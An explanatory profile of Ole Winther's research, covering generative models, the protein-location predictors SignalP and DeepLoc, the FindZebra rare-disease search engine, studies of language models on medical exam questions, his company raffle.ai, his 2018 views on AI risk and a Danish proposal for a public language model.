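*Auxiliary Deep Generative Models* (Maaløe, Sønderby and colleagues, 2016) added extra latent variables to the encoder so that the other latent variables no longer had to be independent. With only 100 labelled digits, the resulting classifier had an error rate of 0.96 per cent on MNIST, compared with 1.06 per cent for the Ladder Network.

In *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers*, Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues (2016) combined a recurrent network, which carries a memory along a sequence, with a chain of latent variables that represents uncertainty. On recordings of 630 speakers, the model's average log probability per test sequence was at least 60,550, about twice the best earlier result of roughly 30,235.

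*BIVA* (Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2019) returned to the problem of unused layers, because a 15-layer ladder model used only its lowest seven. *BIVA* kept all its layers active by adding direct connections between them and a second random path through the encoder.

In 2019, autoregressive models, which generate an image one pixel at a time, already performed better than BIVA on natural images. On the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, BIVA needed 3.08 bits per colour value and the autoregressive PixelCNN++ 2.92, where lower is better. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, have since overtaken both VAEs and GANs in image generation. Winther now lists diffusion models first among his interests in latent variable models, and the Pioneer Centre for AI's list of his publications includes a paper on using them for engineering design.

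### Signal peptides and SignalP

A cell builds each protein as a chain of amino acids and then has to deliver it to the right place. The protein's subcellular location is the compartment where it ends up, such as the nucleus, a mitochondrion or the cell membrane. Many proteins that leave the cell start with a signal peptide, a short stretch that *A Co-attention Mechanism of Jointly Capturing Sequence and Structure Features* compares to a postal code. An enzyme later cuts the signal peptide off. According to *Tools for the Recognition of Sorting Signals*, signal peptides are usually 16 to 30 amino acids long, and about 10 to 20 per cent of the proteins in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) carry one. Signal peptides have a positively charged start, a water-repelling middle and an end that contains the cutting site.

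Testing every protein in the laboratory is impractical, so biologists rely on predictions. According to *A Brief History of Protein Sorting Prediction*, SignalP went online in 1996 as the first machine learning predictor of signal peptides with a web server. Henrik Nielsen, a bioinformatician at DTU, developed it with Gunnar von Heijne and Søren Brunak, who co-wrote the 1990 neural network book. Winther joined much later, and his CV lists only versions 5.0 and 6.0. Nielsen is the last author on SignalP 6.0, the usual position for the senior researcher, and Winther lists him as a key collaborator on his CV.

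SignalP 5.0 combined a convolutional network, which picks out short patterns, with a recurrent one. The five known types of signal peptide differ in how the protein crosses the membrane and which enzyme cuts the peptide. SignalP 5.0 could recognise three of them, but the other two had too few known examples to learn from. Even the larger data set for version 6.0 contained only 113 examples of one and 36 of the other, compared with 3,352 of the most common type.

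Teufel, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2022) solved this in *SignalP 6.0 predicts all five types of signal peptides* by using a protein language model, which learns from millions of unlabelled sequences by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a text model fills in missing words. Even before they trained it on labelled examples, their model separated proteins with signal peptides from those without to some extent.

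A second component, a conditional random field, then labels each position in the sequence. It gives every possible labelling a probability proportional to the exponential of the total of two sums, one for how well each label suits its position and one for how well neighbouring labels fit together. This has the same form as the magnet formula, including the constant Z, except that each position can take more than two values. But here each position interacts only with its neighbours in a chain, so the computer can calculate Z exactly, without a mean-field approximation.

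To compare the two versions fairly, Teufel and colleagues retrained SignalP 5.0 on the new data and made sure that similar proteins did not appear in both the training and test sets. Version 6.0 was better at detecting signal peptides in every combination of type and organism group except one, a type found in archaea. For the two rare types, version 5.0 remained too inaccurate to be useful. Version 6.0 also did better on proteins less than 60 per cent identical to any in the training data. It did not need to know which organism a protein came from, which is useful for samples of soil or seawater, where the species is often unknown. Some specialised programs were still better at the single task they were built for.

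### DeepLoc and the people who use the servers

DeepLoc predicts where in the cell a protein is located. It built on earlier work with recurrent networks by Søren Kaae Sønderby and others. The 2017 version, whose first author was José Juan Almagro Armenteros, was trained on 13,858 proteins in ten locations, according to *Benchmarking subcellular localization and variant tolerance predictors on membrane proteins*. A convolutional network detected short patterns, a recurrent network processed the amino acid sequence in both directions, and an attention mechanism gave more weight to the parts that mattered for the location. In *DeepLoc 2.0*, Thumuluri, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2022) switched to protein language models and allowed a protein to have several locations, as many do.

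In *DeepLoc 2.1*, Ødum, Teufel and colleagues (2024) added a prediction of whether and how a protein attaches to a membrane, which is useful because many drugs act on membrane proteins. They compared it with three older programs, using a different selection of test proteins for each. The accuracies below are for the larger of DeepLoc 2.1's two language models.

| Older program | Test proteins | Older program's accuracy | DeepLoc 2.1's accuracy |
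|---|---|---|---|
| Mem-ADSVM | 803 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| MemPype | 4,431 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| MemType-2L | 4,414 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

DeepLoc 2.1 is much less accurate for peripheral proteins, which attach only loosely to the membrane's surface, than its average scores suggest. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses, was 0.39 for these proteins, compared with 0.94 for proteins that span the membrane. Only about a third of the proteins that DeepLoc 2.1 labelled as peripheral were peripheral. They are hard to tell from soluble proteins, which do not attach to a membrane. A larger language model is unlikely to fix this by itself, since Ødum and colleagues also tried one with 15 billion parameters and found no clear improvement.

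DeepLoc 2.1 is free, requires no login and accepts up to 500 sequences at a time. Most users of these servers are biologists who need the prediction for one step in a longer study. In *Evaluating the Immunogenic Potential of ApxI and ApxII from Actinobacillus pleuropneumoniae* (2025), researchers designing a vaccine against a lung disease of pigs used SignalP 6.0 to choose a protein sequence without a signal peptide. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* (2026) still used version 5.0, on 210 sequences of a horse virus protein, four years after version 6.0 came out.

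Both families of programs have since expanded. DeepLocPro covers bacteria and archaea, and *DeepLocRNA* (Wang, Horlacher and colleagues, 2024) predicts the location of RNA molecules. Winther and Nielsen have also worked with the enzyme researcher Bernard Henrissat on SweetBERT, which applies language models to the chemical names of sugar chains. This work is relevant to a 30-million-kroner project on enzymes that act on carbohydrates, on which Winther is a co-PI until 2027.

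### The doctoral students

Seven researchers, listed first or near the front on the papers, did much of this work. Casper Kaae Sønderby, first author of the ladder paper, and Søren Kaae Sønderby, a co-author of all four generative-model papers from 2015 and 2016, were at Copenhagen's Bioinformatics Centre. Lars Maaløe, Marco Fraccaro and Anders Boesen Lindbo Larsen were at DTU. Microsoft Research funded Fraccaro's PhD there. By 2019 Maaløe had moved to Corti and Fraccaro to Unumed, both companies in Copenhagen, but they still wrote *BIVA* with Winther and Valentin Liévin, who later worked with Winther on medical language models.

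The other two worked on proteins. Almagro Armenteros had moved to the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb in Seville by 2024, after a period at Stanford. The SignalP 6.0 paper lists Felix Teufel at DTU and ETH Zurich, and by 2024 he was at both the University of Copenhagen and the drug company Novo Nordisk.

It is uncertain how many of the seven Winther supervised as PhD students, because co-authoring papers does not prove supervision. He probably supervised Maaløe, Fraccaro and the two Sønderbys, who worked at his institutions and published several papers with him as last author. The evidence is weaker for Larsen. Nielsen is an equally plausible supervisor for Almagro Armenteros and Teufel. None of the seven appear in the recent PhD projects listed on Winther's DTU profile.

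Winther's University of Copenhagen CV of May 2023 lists more than 25 PhD students who had finished and seven who were still studying. He may have been a co-supervisor for a large share of those who had finished, since he was the main supervisor for only one of the four recent PhD students on his DTU profile.

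## Language models in medicine, business and public debate

Winther's work on text began with the diagnosis of rare diseases. Doctors were using Google to diagnose diseases they had never seen. *FindZebra* (Dragusin, Petcu and colleagues, 2013), with Winther as last author, introduced a search engine for rare diseases, which are called "zebras" in medical slang. A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than about one person in 2,000. The paper cites a European study in which 40 per cent of patients with rare diseases had first received a wrong diagnosis, and a quarter had waited between five and 30 years for the right one.

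### FindZebra

FindZebra searched 33,144 documents from ten sources, including Orphanet, Wikipedia and OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. It ranked each document by how probable the words of the query would be if they came from that document. In one of the two versions in the paper, the score is

p(query | D) = Π_i ( f_i + μ c_i ) / ( |D| + μ )

where f_i is the number of times query word i occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length and c_i is the word's share of all the words in the collection. The constant μ was 2,500. Suppose "ataxia" makes up one in every 10,000 words of the collection. A 500-word article that contains it five times gets a factor of 5.25/3,000, or 0.00175, while an article of the same length without the word gets 0.00008. That is 21 times lower but not zero, so a disease can still rank high if one of the patient's symptoms is missing from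 its description. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, returned only articles that contained every word of the query.

The team tested the engine on 56 difficult cases. A clinician on the team wrote five of the queries, 25 came from case reports in a journal of rare diseases, and 26 came from an earlier study of Google as a diagnostic aid. A search counted as successful if an article mainly about the right disease appeared among the first 20 results. The team also tried two customised versions of Google. "Google Custom" searched the whole web but favoured FindZebra's sources, while "Google Restricted" searched only those sources.

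| System | Clinician's queries (5) | Case reports (25) | Earlier Google study (26) | All (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindZebra | 4 | 17 | 17 | 38 |
| Google Custom | 3 | 1 | 17 | 21 |
| Google Search | 2 | 3 | 13 | 18 |
| PubMed | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Google Restricted | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

FindZebra found the right disease in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for ordinary Google. Google did worst when it searched the same sources as FindZebra, so its ranking method was probably a large part of the problem. Google favoured pages with many links pointing to them, and pages on rare diseases have few.

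FindZebra's advantage depended on the type of query. The queries from the case reports averaged 21 words, which suited FindZebra. The earlier study's queries, chosen with Google in mind, averaged five words, and on these FindZebra only tied with Google Custom. Dragusin and colleagues judged the relevance of the results themselves, and they acknowledged that knowing the diagnosis can influence how someone describes the symptoms. They did not test whether doctors made better diagnoses with the engine.

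FindZebra became a DTU spin-out company in 2014, according to Winther's CV. He is its co-founder and chief technology officer.

### Can language models answer medical questions?

In 2022 Winther supervised a project on whether a language model could do some of the reasoning that a search engine leaves to the doctor. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) studied two OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters each: InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and Codex, which it had trained on computer code. Valentin Liévin was at DTU and FindZebra, and Christoffer Hother was at the clinical immunology department of Rigshospitalet. The paper lists the hospital's Center for Genomic Medicine among Winther's affiliations.

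They used three sets of questions:

- MedQA-USMLE comes from the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in over 100 words and offers four answers.
- MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Its questions also have four answers but average only 13 words.
- PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a research paper and a question that it must answer with yes, no or maybe.

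The team compared asking for the answer directly with step-by-step prompting. In step-by-step prompting, the first prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The team then used a second prompt to get the letter of the answer. It also tried medical variants, such as asking the model to think like a medical expert.

Prompting InstructGPT to reason step by step did not improve its accuracy. On the US exam, direct answers were right 46.0 per cent of the time and step-by-step answers were right 46.1 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 40.4 per cent on the Indian questions and from 73.2 to 59.9 per cent on the research abstracts. Adding passages from Wikipedia to the direct prompt raised the two exam scores by one to three percentage points.

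Hother then reviewed 50 of the written explanations, 34 of which had led to a wrong answer. In those 34, he found faulty reasoning in 29, wrong or insufficient knowledge in 25 and a misreading of the question in 17. But 20 of them also contained at least one correct reasoning step, and about half ended without settling on a single answer. One question asked which factor most strongly indicated a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. InstructGPT correctly chose the boy's chromosomal abnormality with one prompt but chose his age with two others. Only one reviewer judged the explanations, and the sample was small, so these proportions are rough.

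Sampling many explanations gave better results. The team gave Codex five worked examples, had it write 100 explanations for each question and counted the answers. If 55 of the 100 end in B, the answer is B, with an estimated probability of 0.55. The explanation is in effect a latent variable, and the count is a Monte Carlo average over its possible values. Winther's 1996 paper with Opper used the same averaging principle. The estimated probabilities were fairly reliable, although less so for PubMedQA.

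Codex scored 60.2 per cent on the US exam, where the pass mark was 60. The margin was about three of the 1,273 questions. In 2023 the team found that Llama-2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.5 per cent. By then GPT-4 had reached 86.1 per cent.

These results are now out of date. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen newer models on the same three sets, and even the weakest scored 67.5 per cent on the US exam. The table shows the best score on each set. Both MedMCQA scores are for questions from the validation set.

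| Question set | Codex, 2022 | Best of fourteen models, 2026 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 60.2% | 94.7% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 59.7% | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 78.2% | 81.6% | 78% |

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports higher scores for other models, the best being 99 per cent on the US exam and 93 per cent on the Indian questions. Models have therefore now passed the expert level on all three sets. Scores have risen least on PubMedQA, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 78.2 per cent in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the same as Codex four years earlier. One likely reason is that people disagree about the right answers, since a single human annotator also reaches only 78 per cent. GPT-6 Sol also seldom recognised when the evidence in an abstract was inconclusive, which is a weakness in medicine.

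High exam scores overstate what the models can do without answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked for a free answer, mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. They also tested for memorisation by showing the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, but they were also accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably explains only a small part of the scores.

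Winther and Liévin also tried combining search with a much smaller language model. *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* (Liévin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of document as a latent variable and uses a variational bound to jointly train the search component and the model that reads the documents. The system scored 55.0 per cent on the US exam and 62.9 per cent on MedMCQA, 5.3 points more than Google's Med-PaLM, which had about 2,500 times as many parameters.

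### raffle.ai

Winther's second company, raffle.ai, applies language technology to searches within organisations. He founded it in Copenhagen in 2018 with Suzanne Lauritzen, and his own page lists him as its chief research officer. According to Raffle's *Revolutionizing Business with AI-Powered Solutions*, the founders wanted to help employees and customers who could not find accurate information with traditional search engines or chatbots.

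The company sells search for websites, workplaces and apps. Preqin's investment database entry *raffle.ai ApS* lists a seed round in January 2020 led by Vækstfonden, the Danish state's investment fund, and a larger round in January 2022 led by the American firm K1 Investment Management. Raffle says it has hundreds of customers, including the energy company E.ON, the software company Visma and the Danish phone company Telmore. Lauritzen has since stepped down as chief executive.

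### Whether to fear AI

Winther made his clearest statement on extreme risk in DTU's *Should we fear AI?* (March 2018). Asked about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI was the biggest threat to mankind, he saw "an element of hysteria" in the debate and did not think people should fear the technology. He said an intelligence on a par with humans was very far off and might come "in a thousand years".

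Winther's main argument was that recent progress had come mostly from running models more than 25 years old on faster computers with more data. He was responding to Musk's belief that the technology was developing exponentially and almost out of control. Winther expected the coming years to bring mainly narrow applications, such as voice and face recognition.

He did take the danger of weapons seriously. He thought that within a few years cheap drones would be able to carry face recognition software and a weapon, and he called for international conventions like those on chemical weapons. He also expected AI to help doctors make diagnoses and choose treatments, which was already the purpose of FindZebra.

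The forecast's horizon of a thousand years is no longer credible, now that the same general-purpose models that write computer code beat the expert score on medical licensing questions. His explanation was partly right, because neural networks are old and computing power did drive much of the progress. But he left out new designs such as the Transformer, which researchers at Google had introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models. More computing power was also a weak reason to expect slow progress, since companies could keep adding it.

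Other researchers have become much more worried. In *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, Sanganee (2026) reported in November that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, planned to warn European leaders about superintelligence. The sources consulted contain no statement by Winther after 2018 on extreme risk. His CV lists several appearances from 2023, including the podcast *24 questions for the professor* and others with Radio 4 and KPMG. It also lists contributions to lex.dk, Denmark's national encyclopaedia.

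### The lex.dk talk and "likely" text

On 12 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Winther gave the opening talk at a conference on AI and knowledge that lex.dk held at the University of Copenhagen. Over 300 people attended, and over 14,000 had watched at least part of it online by the time Mølgaard (2023) wrote to the Danish parliament's digitalisation committee about it. The committee also received lex.dk's white paper *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), in which an editor summarised each talk, so the summary of Winther's talk is not necessarily in his own words.

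According to the summary, Winther explained that developers train a GPT model in two stages. The model first learns the structure of language from huge amounts of internet text. At this point it may produce anything, including instructions for building a bomb. The developers then hire people to rate and rank its answers, and use the ratings to train it towards the behaviour they want. Because GPT is a statistical model, each text it generates is only a likely sequence of words. The white paper's editor, Erik Henz Kjeldsen, goes further in his introductory overview and concludes that ChatGPT is not intelligent.

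The description explains why a model can produce fluent but false text. A false sentence may be as typical of the training text as a true one, and the first stage of training does not check facts. The description also helps explain why InstructGPT favoured certain answer letters in the medical study, regardless of the question.

But "likely" doesn't specify how much knowledge the prediction requires. A model can better predict the next word after a patient's symptoms and the phrase "the most probable diagnosis is" if it has learned some medicine. Similarly, the language model in SignalP 6.0 learned something about signal peptides just by filling in hidden amino acids. The second stage of training also changes what "likely" means, because the model then favours answers that people rated highly instead of imitating typical internet text. Developers now also train models to reason step by step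 without the special prompt that Liévin and Winther used in 2022. The description is still correct as an account of how a model produces text, but it covers little of what the model can do.

The white paper lists three recommendations from Winther:

- Regulate the internet and social media, because people can and will use stronger AI for manipulation.
- Remove screens from the *folkeskole*, the Danish public primary and lower secondary school, because social media and other temptations distract the pupils.
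- Use AI tools in teaching to give each pupil individual help around the clock.

The last two are hard to combine, since an AI tutor normally needs a screen. They are compatible if pupils use the tutor mainly at home or on devices without social media, but the summary does not include such a plan.

### A public alternative to commercial models

Two months later Winther joined a more ambitious proposal. On 15 June 2023 the newspaper *Politiken* published an article that he signed with Anders Søgaard, Sune Lehmann, Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Michael Bang Petersen, all professors at Danish universities. The other four had already written about language models there in May, in Adler-Nissen, Søgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Can you date more than one chatbot at a time?*

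In the June 2023 article *Create a public alternative to the tech giants*, Søgaard, Lehmann and three colleagues compared the moment to the rise of social media, when a few companies gained control of the networks that connect people. Their main example was a municipal clerk who wants help from a language model. GPT-4 was the best tool, but using it with citizens' personal data could break the law, and the legal alternatives were far worse.

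The five wanted regulation. They suggested that lawmakers could require companies to declare whether a model works better for some groups of people than others, and could ban features designed to hold users' attention, such as endless scrolling. They also wanted stable access to commercial models and action against monopolies. But they feared that the EU's AI rules would come too late and did not think regulation would be enough.

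They also proposed a public model, Danish or European, which they compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory. They expected open-source projects to struggle on their own against OpenAI and Google, because the companies had easier access to users, more feedback from them and far more computers. They argued that a public body could reach citizens through existing public services and attract staff who were leaving the companies. Running the model daily would cost more than training it, and they suggested raising money from foundations, private donors and politicians, possibly also outside Denmark.

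The five made a stronger case that a public model was needed than that it was practical. They gave no budget, and as evidence that skilled staff would come, they said universities were receiving more applications from people at the companies. Open models have also improved faster than the five expected. In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested six smaller models with freely available weights, and two scored above the human expert level on the US medical exam. GPT-4 had narrowly missed that level in 2023. A municipality or hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending personal data to a company. This eases the clerk's problem, but large companies made these models too, so the dependence that worried the five remains.

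Danish institutions have taken up parts of the idea on a smaller scale. In *Sprogmodeller i Danmark*, KL, the association of Danish municipalities, considers how the country should use language models and whether it should develop its own. Center for Humanities Computing's *Lex.llm* describes a joint project by Aarhus University and the encyclopaedia lex.dk to make language models more accurate about Danish facts and culture, partly by training existing models further. According to Aarhus University, the partners are also building a chatbot that answers from the encyclopaedia's articles and shows its sources. The developers of another model, DanskGPT, trained it on about three billion Danish words and spent around 100,000 kroner on computing, according to a presentation published by the University of Copenhagen. None of these projects is a general public rival to the commercial models, and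 the sources consulted do not show whether the EU has pursued one.
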